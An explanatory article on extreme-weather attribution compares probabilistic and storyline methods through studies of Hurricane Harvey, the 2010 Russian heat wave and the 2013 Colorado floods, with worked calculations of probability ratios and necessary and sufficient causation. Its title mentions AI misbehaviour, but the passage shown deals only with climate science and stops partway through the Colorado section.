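# Storyline and probabilistic attribution of extreme weather, and their use for claims about AI misbehaviour

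## What the two approaches ask after an extreme event

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how a cause, usually human-caused warming, changed the likelihood or severity of a particular heat wave, flood, drought or storm. The field is a little over twenty years old and has two main approaches. In the probabilistic approach, which some authors call risk-based, researchers compare how often a class of events occurs with and without warming, whatever weather pattern produces them. In the storyline approach, they take the observed weather pattern as given and ask how warming changed the severity of the event. Sound studies using different approaches can give answers about the same storm that look very different.

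### Two studies of Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August 2017 and hardly moved for four days, because areas of high pressure to its northwest and northeast left almost no wind to steer it. A rain gauge at Baytown, near Houston, collected 1,043 mm in three days. More than 80 people died, and the flooding affected over 100,000 homes.

In *Attribution of extreme rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, August 2017*, van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues (2017) used the probabilistic approach to estimate how much more often rain like Harvey's now falls. They defined the event as a three-day rainfall total on the US Gulf Coast, looked for a trend in gauge records going back to the 1880s, and compared it with the output of climate models. They concluded that warming had made such rainfall about three times as likely (with a range of 1.5 to 5), or equivalently about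 15% more intense (8% to 19%). The statistics pool extreme rain from hurricanes with extreme rain from the other kinds of low-pressure system that affect this coast. The team left Harvey's own rain out of the trend calculation.

*Quantitative attribution of climate effects on Hurricane Harvey's extreme rainfall in Texas* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much climate trends since 1980 added to the rain from this particular storm. The team ran a regional weather model 60 times with the actual atmospheric conditions of late August 2017, varying the model's resolution and its treatment of clouds and rain. The median run came within 1% of the rain that fell on southeast Texas. They then removed the trends since 1980 from the sea surface and the atmosphere and ran the storm another 60 times. Median rainfall fell by 20%, with the middle half of the runs showing reductions of 10% to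 35%. Removing only the sea-surface warming reduced rainfall by 3%, while removing only the atmospheric trends reduced it by 17%. The team states that it assumes Harvey would also have formed and stalled in the cooler climate, so the result doesn't show whether such storms have become more common.

The 15% is measured against the climate of the 1880s and the 20% against that of 1980, so they are not two estimates of the same quantity. The 20% is also a decrease from the present amount, equivalent to an increase of about a quarter from the amount in the cooler climate. Wang and colleagues caution that natural variability probably caused part of the trend they removed. The introduction to their paper mistakenly gives the earlier team's 15% as an increase in the probability of extreme rain, when it was an increase in the amount.

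### Probabilities in two worlds

Both teams compared the world as it is (the factual world) with the same world without the suspected cause (the counterfactual world). Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so researchers have to construct it. They may run a climate model without the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, or they may use the observed relation between rainfall and global temperature to estimate rainfall in a cooler climate. Shepherd (2016), in *A common framework for approaches to extreme event attribution*, points out that using historical observations assumes that all of the observed climate change is human-caused.

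Weather is chaotic, so a single model run reveals little about probabilities. Researchers instead run one model many times from slightly different starting states, creating an ensemble, and count how often the event occurs. They must first define a class of events that includes the one that happened, by choosing a variable, a region, a duration and a threshold. These choices can greatly change the estimated probability. Rain as heavy as Harvey's has a return period (the average interval between such events in a given climate) of more than 9,000 years at any one gauge, but roughly 800 years if it may fall anywhere along the Gulf Coast.

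Write p₁ for the yearly probability of the event in the factual world and p₀ for its probability in the counterfactual world. The two standard measures are then the probability ratio (PR) and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR):

PR = p₁ / p₀

FAR = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 1/PR

Suppose that a model produces 3,000 years of each world, and that the rainfall passes the threshold in 30 of the factual years and 10 of the counterfactual ones. Then p₁ is 1 in 100 and p₀ is 1 in 300. Warming has shortened the return period from 300 years to 100, the PR is 3, and the FAR is two thirds. (A return period of 100 years means a 1% chance every year. Two such events can fall in consecutive years.)

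The FAR is easy to misuse because it is a share of the present probability, not of the rain. A PR of 3 gives a FAR of two thirds, but Harvey's rain was estimated to have become only about 15% heavier. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), an overview for the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes a study that put the FAR for Harvey's rainfall at about three quarters, multiplied it by $90 billion of damage, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Some of the researchers later cautioned that the FAR describes a class of events and is not generally suited to measuring the human contribution to a specific impact.

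Shepherd also objects that the FAR measures only necessary causation, meaning that the event would not have happened without the cause. It does not measure whether the cause was enough to bring the event about. For example, an event with p₁ of 1 in 1,000 and p₀ of zero has a FAR of 1, the highest possible value. But it is still a once-in-a-thousand-years event in the warmer world, because it also needs very unusual weather.

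### The generalized extreme value distribution

Counting how often an event occurs in simulations doesn't work when the event's return period is much longer than the simulations. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues had 120 simulated years from one climate model and 565 from another, far too few to sample a 9,000-year event. They discarded a third model because its extreme rainfall was unrealistic. The usual remedy is to fit a curve to the more ordinary extremes and use its tail to estimate the probability of rarer ones.

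Most attribution studies of this kind use the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV. Probability theory singles it out as the limiting form for the largest value in a long block of observations, such as the wettest three days of each year. The probability that a year's maximum stays below some amount x is

F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location parameter μ sets where the yearly maxima cluster, and the scale parameter σ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail thins out slowly and has no upper end. If ξ is zero, the formula passes over into a simpler one whose tail thins out exponentially. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ, and anything beyond it has a probability of exactly zero.

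Van Oldenborgh and colleagues account for climate change by scaling the distribution with global mean temperature, so that the curve for 2017 is a stretched version of the curve for 1900. The gap between the curves can be measured as a change in the probability of a given amount of rain, or as a change in the amount of rain at a given probability, so a threefold rise in likelihood and a 15% rise in intensity can describe the same result. Far out in the tail of a GEV with positive ξ, multiplying every amount by k multiplies the probability of passing a given threshold by about k^(1/ξ). With k = 1.15 and an illustrative ξ of 0.13, that factor is 2.9.

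The weak point is the extrapolation, because the team had to assume that an event as rare as Harvey behaves like more common extremes. They call this assumption reasonable, but none of their datasets was long enough to test it.

### Why scientists trust moisture more than winds

Warming can alter an extreme event thermodynamically, by making the atmosphere warmer and moister, or dynamically, by changing circulation. Circulation is the pattern of winds and pressure that steers weather, such as a blocking high that stays over a continent or the weak winds that held Harvey in place. Climate scientists are far more confident in estimates of the thermodynamic contribution.

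Some of that confidence comes from basic physics. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation determines how much water vapour air can hold at a given temperature. *Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) puts the increase in this capacity at about 7% per degree Celsius of warming, compounding with each degree. Near the oceans, relative humidity tends to stay the same as the air warms, so the amount of vapour in the air rises at the same rate, and a storm that draws in the surrounding air has more water to drop.

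Rainfall may not increase by exactly 7% per degree of warming. In the Gulf Coast gauge records, extreme three-day rainfall has increased by 12% to 22% over a period with roughly one degree of warming, or about twice the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism in which condensing vapour releases heat that strengthens the winds and updraughts, which then pull in more moisture. One of their two climate models reproduced the doubled rate, while the other stayed close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. The size of the thermodynamic effect is therefore debatable even where its direction is clear.

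For circulation, even the direction of the change is often unclear. Shepherd points out that differences in energy drive the winds, not the total, so a warmer atmosphere need not be stormier, as is popularly argued. The poles are warming faster than the tropics, which tends to shrink the temperature difference between them. Trenberth and colleagues cite large ensembles from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, in which the changes in circulation due to warming remain fairly small compared with natural variability even 60 years into the future. A big shift in one model run can change considerably in the next run, or in another model. Because the signal is so small, observations don't help much either. In Harvey's case, van Oldenborgh and colleagues saw no clear evidence that warming had made the storm itself more likely.

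### Origins of the two approaches

In January 2003 Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, wrote a commentary for the journal *Nature* while the flooded Thames stood about 30 centimetres from his kitchen door. A spokesperson for the UK Met Office had just said on the radio that warming might make such floods more frequent but that it was impossible to attribute this one to past emissions. Tandon quotes Allen's response, which asked whether attribution would always be impossible in principle or was only impossible for now. Shepherd credits the commentary with introducing the probabilistic approach to climate science.

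The summer of 2003 was the hottest on record in central and western Europe. Stott, Stone and Allen published the first formal attribution study of an extreme event in 2004, also in *Nature*. They set a threshold of 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average, which no earlier summer on record had exceeded. They then used a climate model to compare the risk of crossing it with and without human influence. They judged it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which means a PR of 2 or more and a FAR of at least one half.

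Stott, Stone and Allen left the 2003 heat wave itself out of their calculation to avoid selection bias, since including an event chosen because it is extreme would distort any estimate of how common extremes are. Their finding was about hot summers in general. Shepherd compares this kind of claim to the link between smoking and lung cancer, where smoking raises the risk but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease in any one patient.

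Researchers applied the method widely over the following decade, with most success on heat. Results for storms and floods were often inconclusive because these events depend heavily on atmospheric circulation. Trenberth and colleagues objected that the method tended to miss real human influences, and used the Colorado floods of September 2013 as their main example. They proposed taking the weather pattern as given, without estimating its likelihood, and asking how known changes in sea temperature, sea level and atmospheric moisture had altered its effects.

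Trenberth and colleagues used the example of Sandy, the storm that flooded parts of New York in October 2012. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had rerun its forecasts of Sandy with the sea off the US coast set to its long-term average temperature, 1 to 1.5 °C cooler than it was at the time. The storm's track barely changed, but with the real, warmer sea it produced 35% more precipitation and its winds were 3.6 metres per second faster. The experiment measured the effect of all the extra warmth, and Trenberth and colleagues attributed only a third to a half of that warmth to human activity.

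Shepherd, the third author of that paper, named the two approaches "risk-based" and "storyline" in 2016. He compared the storyline approach to accident investigation, in which investigators trace several contributing factors and assess the role of each. Some of the work he had in mind predated the label, including a 2013 study by Hoerling and colleagues that analyzed the 2011 Texas drought and heat wave. The study stressed natural variability but attributed about 0.7 °C, or 20% of the heat wave's magnitude, to human-caused warming.

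### From weak to strong conditioning

A result is conditional if researchers compute it with the circulation, or some other feature of the situation, held fixed, and unconditional if they compute it across all circulations. In practice, this is a matter of degree. Many probabilistic studies save computing time by using models with observed sea surface temperatures built in, which Shepherd regards as a first step towards conditioning on circulation and eventually on the individual weather situation. In *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026) arrange the main current methods by how conditional they are.

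| Method | What researchers hold fixed | What they can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Little or nothing about the weather pattern | Change in likelihood and intensity for a class of events |
| Circulation analogues | A broad pressure pattern, matched to similar days in the record | Change in events with similar circulation |
| Forecast-based | The state of the atmosphere some days, weeks or months before the event | Intensity at short lead times, likelihood at longer ones |
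| Spectrally nudged storylines | The observed large-scale winds, imposed on a climate model | Change in intensity, duration and extent |
| Pseudo-global warming | The observed weather at the edges of a regional model, shifted to a warmer or cooler climate | Change in intensity and extent |

Forecast-based attribution shows most clearly that storyline and probabilistic attribution lie on a continuous scale. A forecast that starts three days before a heat wave already contains the weather pattern, and all its runs resemble the real event, while one that starts months earlier contains almost no trace of it. Nicholas Leach, an Oxford researcher who uses the method, told Tandon that a longer lead time lets him "shift the dial" from storyline to probabilistic attribution.

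Strong conditioning removes most of the random variation in the weather, so a modest effect of warming becomes visible in a single event, but it gives no estimate of how the event's likelihood has changed. Thompson and colleagues add that the imposed winds may belong to a circulation that would not be as plausible in a much warmer climate. Weakly conditioned methods estimate the change in likelihood, but they combine events with different physical causes, and for the most extreme events they can assign zero probability to something that has just happened.

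Which approach is more useful also depends on who is asking. Thompson and colleagues suggest that policymakers and courts may not care how an event unfolded, in which case a probabilistic result could be enough for them. Shepherd thought that storyline results might also serve in liability cases, because they quantify the event that did the damage. He thought they could help with planning too, because people pay more readily for defences against a flood they remember than against a hypothetical one.

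## The Russian heat wave of 2010: size against frequency

In July 2010 a blocking high stayed over western Russia for weeks, and the region had its warmest July since at least 1880, more than 5 °C above the long-term average. Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, cite 55,000 deaths, a 25% drop in the year's crop production and losses of more than $15 billion. Two research groups studied the role of warming and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One group called the heat wave mainly natural. The other estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without warming, and stated that its results contradicted the first group's.

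### How much of the heat was natural

In *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) first looked for a warming trend in July temperatures in a box roughly centred on Moscow, from 50° to 60° north and 35° to 55° east. They found none. A straight line fitted to the years 1880 to 2009 falls by 0.1 °C. The second half of the period was not significantly warmer than the first, and the ten warmest Julys before 2010 were spread across the record.

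They then tested whether the conditions of that summer had made the block likely. They ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and another 50 times each with average conditions for 1971–2000. On average, the models responded only weakly to the 2010 conditions, and the pattern of the response did not match the real event. Individual runs produced blocks and heat much like those of 2010, but only by chance. They also checked a forecast model, and its forecasts from early June showed no increased probability of prolonged blocking in July. In forecasts from late June, the average duration of blocking roughly doubled, but by then the block was already present in the starting data.

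Dole and colleagues concluded that natural variability in the atmosphere was the main cause of the heat wave, and that greenhouse warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its size. They acknowledged that 50 runs are too few to assess changes in the tails of the distribution, which determine the probability of an extreme July. They also used 22 climate models to estimate how often July temperatures in the region would pass various thresholds up to 2100, and suggested that the region might be about to enter a period in which such heat waves rapidly become more likely.

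### How often a warming climate breaks records

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of extreme events in a warming world*, studied how often records are set. In a stable climate, each of the first n years in a series is equally likely to be the hottest, so the nth year has a 1/n chance of setting a record. Over the last ten years of a 100-year series, the expected number of records is 1/91 + 1/92 + … + 1/100, or 0.105.

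To estimate the expected number of heat records with warming, they split the July temperatures from Moscow's weather station into a smooth trend and year-to-year variation around it. They then generated many artificial series with the same spread of random variation, some with the trend and some without, and counted the records. The trend multiplied the expected number of records in the last decade by about five. If one in five such records would have occurred without warming, the probability that warming was needed for any one of them is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

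A new record counts the same in this calculation whether it beats the old one by a tenth of a degree or by several degrees, so the size of the 2010 anomaly does not affect the result. Rahmstorf and Coumou relied on other studies that attribute most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, and did not investigate why Moscow had warmed.

### One pair of curves, two readings

Otto and colleagues argued that the two conclusions were compatible, because an event's size can be mostly natural even when most of its present probability comes from warming. To show this they needed a large ensemble, which they got from weather@home, a project that runs climate models on volunteers' home computers. They compared about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s with about 1,200 of the 2000s. A heat wave of the 2010 magnitude had a return period of 99 years in the 1960s and 33 years in the 2000s, so its probability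 had tripled. In the same simulations, a heat wave with a return period of 33 years had become about 1 °C hotter, a small part of the 2010 anomaly of more than 5 °C.

The team also estimated the change from observations by fitting a distribution to the hottest fifth of the Julys since 1950. With no trend, a July as hot as that of 2010 would have a return period of about 1,000 years. Including the trend shortened this to about 250 years, a three- to fourfold increase in probability. The two methods agree fairly well on the ratio, but their estimates of the event's return period in the present climate differ by a factor of more than seven.

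Otto and colleagues call their results illustrative, with good reason. Their model was 3 °C too hot over western Russia, and the FAR of a heat wave depends on where the threshold lies relative to the model's temperatures. Their estimate therefore depends on how they corrected the error. They also compared two decades without separating human influence from other changes between them. Payne (2012), in *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum*, nevertheless reported for Carbon Brief that man-made climate change had made the heat wave three times more likely, which Otto and colleagues had said they were not trying to establish.

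Their main point still holds despite these weaknesses. Dole and Rahmstorf both reviewed the paper. NOAA's *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave*, from the US agency where Dole worked, likewise describes Dole's study as about magnitude and Rahmstorf's as about the likelihood of a record.

### A worked example

A small amount of warming can have a large effect on the probability of an extreme event. Suppose that a region's July temperatures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and that warming raises every July by 0.75 °C without changing the spread. The event is a July at least 4.5 °C above the old mean.

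Warming accounts for 0.75 °C of the 4.5 °C anomaly at the threshold, or 17%. In the old climate, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it is p₀ = 0.00135, or once in about 740 years. In the new climate, the mean is 0.75 °C higher, so the threshold is 3.75 °C above it, or 2.5 standard deviations. The probability rises to p₁ = 0.00621, or once in about 160 years. The PR is therefore 4.6 and the FAR is 0.78.

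The two measures also move in opposite directions as the event becomes more extreme. The table shows the calculation for other thresholds, with the same warming and spread.

| Threshold above the old mean | Warming's share of the anomaly | p₀ | p₁ | PR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 50% | 0.159 | 0.309 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 3.0 °C | 25% | 0.0228 | 0.0668 | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 °C | 17% | 0.00135 | 0.00621 | 4.6 | 0.78 |
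| 6.0 °C | 12.5% | 0.000032 | 0.000233 | 7.3 | 0.86 |

Warming accounts for a smaller share of a more severe heat wave's size because it contributes the same 0.75 °C however large the anomaly is. It also raises the probability of a more severe heat wave by a larger factor, because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail. "Mainly natural", as a claim about size, and "mainly due to warming", as a claim about probability, are therefore most likely to both be true of an exceptionally severe heat wave.

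The result also depends on how much July temperatures vary. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, reproduces a figure from Rahmstorf and Coumou in which Moscow's July temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.71 °C. With that value, the PR in the example falls from 4.6 to about 3.3, because the same warming is smaller relative to the natural variation. The example also assumes that warming shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. Otto and colleagues made the same assumption in their analysis of observations, and their simulations of the two decades were consistent with it.

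### The disagreement about the trend

The distinction between size and frequency reconciles the two main conclusions, but not the two estimates of how much the region had warmed. If the warming in the example is zero, the PR is 1. Likewise, if July temperatures in western Russia had not risen, as the straight-line fit of Dole and colleagues suggested, a shift in the mean could not have made the heat wave more likely.

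Otto and colleagues therefore estimated the trend differently. They used only data from 1950 onwards, because earlier records may contain jumps caused by moving weather stations from city centres to airports. They compared the region's July temperatures with the global mean instead of fitting a straight line through time, and found that the region had warmed 1.9 ± 0.8 times as fast as the globe. Stefan Rahmstorf's RealClimate blog post *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011) cites satellite data that show 1.4 °C of July warming around Moscow between 1979 and 2009.

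A long average can easily miss recent warming. Suppose the 0.75 °C in the example had arrived only in the last 20 years of a 130-year record. It would raise the average of the second 65 years by 0.23 °C. With a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.26 °C between two 65-year averages, so comparing the two halves would probably show nothing significant. Dole and colleagues could fairly report that they had detected no trend, but that is weak evidence that recent warming was too small to affect the odds.

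### Necessary and sufficient causes

Rahmstorf and Coumou claimed that one event, the 2010 record, would probably not have occurred without warming. Otto and colleagues preferred a claim about a class of events, that 80% of the current risk was attributable to the trend. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, including Otto, worked out when a claim about a single event is legitimate in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015).

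They define two probabilities. The probability of necessary causation (PN) applies when the cause was present and the event happened. It is the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) applies when the cause was absent and the event did not happen. It is the probability that adding the cause would have brought the event about. Under two assumptions, both follow from p₀ and p₁:

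PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

PN has the same formula as the FAR, so the worked example has a PN of 0.78. Its PS is 1 − 0.99379/0.99865, or about 0.005. Warming was probably necessary for the event, but it would almost never be enough to turn an ordinary July into such an extreme one.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) with a person who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits someone a kilometre away. The shot was necessary for the injury, so PN is close to 1. But a bullet fired at random over that distance almost never hits anybody, so PS is close to zero. A court would still convict, because legal responsibility depends on necessity. In civil cases, the threshold is a PN of one half. PS is more useful when planning for the consequences of continued emissions, because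 planners want to know whether the emissions will be enough to produce the event.

PS can be much higher over a longer period. For the European heat wave of 2003, Hannart and colleagues chose illustrative probabilities of 0.0008 without human influence and 0.008 with it, which give a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072 for that one summer. When they redefined the event as at least one such heat wave in 200 years, PN and PS were both about 0.8. This assumes a constant climate over the 200 years, which they concede is unrealistic.

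The formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that the weather does not influence the cause (exogeneity), which modellers satisfy by imposing greenhouse gas levels on a simulation from outside. The second is that warming never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened (monotonicity). Hannart and colleagues consider exceptions physically unrealistic for many kinds of event, but the assumption is open to doubt for a heat wave that depends on a block. Dole and colleagues cite high-resolution simulations in which blocks over Europe and the Atlantic become less frequent by the late 21st century. If warming can stop some blocks from forming, it can prevent some heat waves while causing others. In that case the formulas give only lower bounds, and the true PN in the example could be higher than 0.78.

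Even when both assumptions hold, 0.78 is an average over all Julys that pass the threshold. In the example, warming was necessary for Julys between 4.5 °C and 5.25 °C above the old mean, which would have fallen short without the extra 0.75 °C. These make up 78% of the Julys above the threshold, and the other 22% would have passed it anyway. If a July was known to be exactly 4.5 °C above the old mean, warming was certainly necessary for it to pass the threshold. But without warming, that July would still have been 3.75 °C above the old mean, hot enough to do a great deal of harm.

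A study that Tandon describes did not account for this. Like the study of Harvey's damage, it multiplied the total harm by the FAR, attributing almost 45,000 of the 55,000 Russian deaths to warming. Critics object that this method treats an event below the threshold as harmless.

A low probability without warming does not establish necessity either, because an event can be very rare in both worlds. Necessity depends on how small p₀ is compared with p₁. *Perception of climate change*, a 2012 paper on hot extremes more than three standard deviations above the 1951–1980 average, describes the Moscow heat of 2010 as a consequence of global warming because its likelihood without warming was "exceedingly small". The worked example uses a threshold of exactly three standard deviations, and more than a fifth of its extreme Julys would have happened without warming.

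Warming and natural causes can both have a high PN. In the example, a July with average weather would be only 0.75 °C above the old mean, so unusual weather was necessary too. Hannart and colleagues note that the data often support several necessary causes for an unusual event, but rarely a sufficient one. The probabilities for different causes are therefore not shares of responsibility and don't have to add up to 100%.

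### Why this was not storyline against probabilistic attribution

Neither Dole and colleagues nor Rahmstorf and Coumou held the circulation fixed, so their dispute was not an early contest between the storyline and probabilistic approaches, even though Dole and colleagues wrote about one particular block and Rahmstorf and Coumou counted records. In the simulations by Dole and colleagues, the models generated their own winds, and the team wanted to see whether a block would appear. Those simulations used the sea temperatures of July 2010, but a probabilistic study can also use observed sea temperatures, as Otto and colleagues did when they estimated a change in frequency.

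Researchers can ask about size or frequency with or without conditioning on the circulation. The two studies of Hurricane Harvey both estimated a change in the amount of rain, one across all storms on the Gulf Coast and the other for Harvey's own weather pattern. Frequency can also be conditional. One could count how often July temperatures pass a threshold only in Julys with a block like that of 2010, and the resulting ratio may differ from the ratio for all Julys. Otto (2017), in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events*, explains the Russian discrepancy by the difference between intensity and frequency, and treats conditioning on the circulation or on sea temperatures as a separate, subtler choice that can change the results just as much.

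Later accounts make it easy to confuse the distinction between size and frequency with the one between storyline and probabilistic methods. Thompson and colleagues cite the Russian studies as an example of how different methods can seem to contradict each other, and soon afterwards divide methods into unconditioned probabilistic and conditioned storyline ones. A reader could assume that the Russian studies divide the same way. Any answer about size can also look like a storyline answer, although probabilistic studies estimate size too.

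Unconditional and conditional results can also have the same value, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. In the worked example, warming makes the once-in-740-years July 0.75 °C hotter, which is an unconditional result about size. It also makes any given July 0.75 °C hotter when the weather pattern is held fixed, which is a conditional result. The two figures match only because the example adds the same amount of warming to every July. They would differ if warming made blocks rarer, or if it dried the soil so that blocked summers heated up more than others.

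## The Colorado floods of September 2013: four analyses of one storm

Four groups of scientists analysed the week of rain that caused the Colorado floods of September 2013. Two of the four took the weather pattern as given, which nobody had done in the dispute over the Russian heat wave. One group concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely, while another concluded that climate change had added 30% to the rain that fell. Their conclusions differ partly because they asked different questions, but they also disagreed about facts, such as which sea the water came from.

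### The storm

The rain began on 9 September along the Front Range, where the Great Plains meet the Rocky Mountains, and lasted about a week. On 12 September, 231 mm fell on Boulder, almost double the city's previous daily record, set in July 1919. The week's total of 436 mm was close to what Boulder normally gets in a year. Fort Carson, less than 150 km away, received 301 mm in one day, a state record. Death counts range from eight to ten, and damage estimates from $2 billion to almost $4 billion.

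The weather pattern was unusual for September. A slow-moving low lay over the southwestern United States and a blocking high over the Canadian Rockies, and the flow between them carried very moist air north into Colorado. Trenberth and colleagues note that the three highest September measurements of water vapour over Denver since 1956 were all made on 12 and 13 September 2013. When the wind pushes such air against the mountains from the east, the air rises, cools and drops its water as rain. In NOAA's article *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame for 2013 Colorado flood*, the meteorologist Klaus Wolter explains that the faster and higher the air rises, the heavier the rain.

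A very similar storm, the remnant of a major hurricane, struck the region in September 1938. *An extreme event of our own*, a slide presentation about the floods by Wolter, Hoerling and colleagues, lists five more storms between 1965 and 1999 that dropped at least 10 inches (254 mm) on parts of the Front Range within a day to a week. Long-term weather stations missed most of them, so Wolter and colleagues suspect that such storms are more common than the label "1000-year event" implies. The gaps in the record also make any estimate of the 2013 storm's rarity uncertain.

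### More moisture but fewer heavy rains

Hoerling, Wolter and colleagues used the probabilistic approach in *Northeast Colorado Extreme Rains Interpreted in a Climate Change Context* (2014). They ran GEOS-5, a NASA model of the atmosphere, twelve times over the years 1871 to 2013, with observed sea temperatures, sea ice and greenhouse gas levels as inputs. They defined the event as heavy five-day rainfall in September, averaged over a box covering northeast Colorado. The box is larger than the area of the worst rain, partly because the model's grid cells are 1° wide (roughly 100 km) and partly to avoid selection bias. Rainfall over the box averaged 84 mm from 10 to 14 September 2013.

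They then compared the simulated Septembers of 1983–2012 with those of 1871–1900. By the later period, the simulated world had warmed by 0.9 °C and the air over northeast Colorado held about 6% more water vapour, but heavy rain had become less frequent. Five-day totals above the 95th percentile occurred 12% less often (PR 0.88), and totals above the 99th percentile 44% less often (PR 0.56), although the 99th percentile itself fell by only about 8%, from 49 mm to 45 mm.

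To understand this result, Hoerling and colleagues sorted the simulated five-day periods by how moist the air was. In the driest tenth, very few totals passed 35 mm and none passed 50 mm. In the moistest tenth, totals ranged from light rain to the extremes. Moist air was therefore necessary for extreme rain, but not sufficient. Wolter and colleagues describe the relationship as loose, with water vapour accounting for less than a quarter of the variance in rainfall.

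Something else in the simulations must have outweighed the added moisture. Hoerling and colleagues suspected the circulation or the vertical stability of the air, but did not test either. In the NOAA article, Wolter explains the circulation idea by noting that the storms of 1938 and 2013 both had tropical origins, and that some models project fewer storms of this type as greenhouse gases increase. The stability idea is that if the air higher up has also warmed, moist air near the ground may no longer rise as easily.

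The 44% decline is weaker evidence than it looks. A five-day total of 49 mm is well short of the 84 mm that fell in 2013, so the decline applies to much more ordinary rain. Each 30-year period supplied 10,800 five-day totals, of which the top 1% is only 108. Because the totals overlap, one simulated storm can account for several of them, leaving even fewer independent cases. Hoerling and colleagues give no uncertainty range for the decline, and the slides describe the scatter in the results as "quite large". The study also compares two periods of history, so natural fluctuations in sea temperature may explain part of the difference. The team cautions that the result comes from one model and needs confirmation from others.

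For September 2013, none of the 12 simulations produced rain like that of the real storm. Hoerling and colleagues inferred that the sea temperatures and greenhouse gases of that year were not the main drivers and that chance played a large part, though they acknowledged that a flaw in the model might explain the result. They still considered the model suitable for their purpose because it reproduced the observed statistics of five-day September rain. Over the full historical simulations, it also generated a few storms stronger than that of 2013.

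NOAA's press release, *Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods* (2014), goes further than this evidence. It opens by stating that climate change did not make the flooding of the previous September more likely or more intense. Hoerling and colleagues had estimated a change in a class of events, not the effect of warming on this particular storm. Wolter was more careful in the NOAA article. He limited the finding to one region and to September, and wanted to repeat the analysis for late spring, the wettest time of year there.

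### Taking the weather pattern as given

Trenberth and colleagues called the headline unfortunate. They proposed replacing questions about likelihood with questions that start from the weather that occurred. After a flood, researchers would ask where the moisture came from and whether a warmer sea had added to it. After a drought, they would ask how far global warming had increased evaporation from the soil and thereby the risk of wildfire. For a heat wave, they would separate the effect of dry ground from the extra heat of global warming. For a storm, they would ask whether warmer water had strengthened it and whether a higher sea level had worsened the surge.

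Two of their examples concern storm surges. Sandy drew energy from warmer water and struck when the sea was about 19 cm higher than a century before. Trenberth and colleagues thought it quite possible that New York's subways and tunnels would not have flooded if warming had not raised the sea level and increased the storm's size and strength. When Typhoon Haiyan devastated the Philippines in November 2013, the sea there was some 30 cm higher than in 1993. They acknowledge that a natural cycle in the Pacific played a major role in that rise. At the global average rate of 3.3 mm a year, the sea would have risen less than 7 cm in those two decades, so the high water had a large effect, but the human contribution to that effect was much smaller.

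They also complained that their colleagues rarely asked such questions. The study by Hoerling and colleagues appeared in a collection of 22 papers on the extremes of 2013. Eight of the papers dealt with heavy rain or snow, and none of them traced where the water had come from. Three others dealt with drought in California. One of these, *Examining the Contribution of the Observed Global Warming Trend to the California Droughts* (Funk, Hoell and Stone, 2014), removed the long-term warming of the oceans from a climate model and found no significant change in the state's rainfall. Funk and colleagues acknowledged that heat also worsens a drought by increasing evaporation, but their experiments did not measure this.

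Trenberth and colleagues traced the moisture in the Colorado floods to the Pacific west of Mexico. In August 2013 the sea surface there was warmer than 30 °C, which was more than 1 °C above normal and hotter than anywhere else in the western hemisphere's oceans. Satellites measured 75 mm of water vapour in the air above it, and satellite images from September show a river of moisture running from south of Baja California to eastern Colorado. Trenberth and colleagues argued that such high sea temperatures and record amounts of vapour probably would not have occurred without climate change.

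This is a claim of necessary causation, and their evidence for it is thin. They acknowledge that the same patch of sea had been as warm before, in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific warms naturally. Since 1997 the water there had averaged a little over 0.4 °C above its earlier mean, less than half the August 2013 anomaly. Their satellite images show vapour in the middle and upper atmosphere, but most of the water in the air is lower down. They ran no simulation of the storm, so they could not estimate how much rain warming had added. They mention a 5% increase in atmospheric moisture from warmer seas, and argue that winds and mountains concentrate that moisture further.

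Their criticism of the model used by Hoerling and colleagues is more persuasive. In their experience, a model needs grid cells about a quarter as wide as that model's to simulate rivers of moisture like the one in this storm realistically, and coarser grids can get the amount of moisture wrong. They objected to attributing an event with a model that could not reproduce it, and thought one model was not enough. They conceded that Hoerling and colleagues were probably right that the weather pattern was rare and showed no discernible influence of climate change.

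### Tracing the water and counting the extremes

Wolter then joined Friederike Otto and Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, who had worked on the Russian heat wave and would work on Harvey, for a second probabilistic study. In *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*, Eden, Wolter and colleagues (2016) first checked the claim about the Pacific. They traced the moist air back along the winds for up to ten days from each grid cell around Boulder where rain fell, for every six hours from 10 to 16 September. They then added up the evaporation along each path to estimate how much water each area had supplied.

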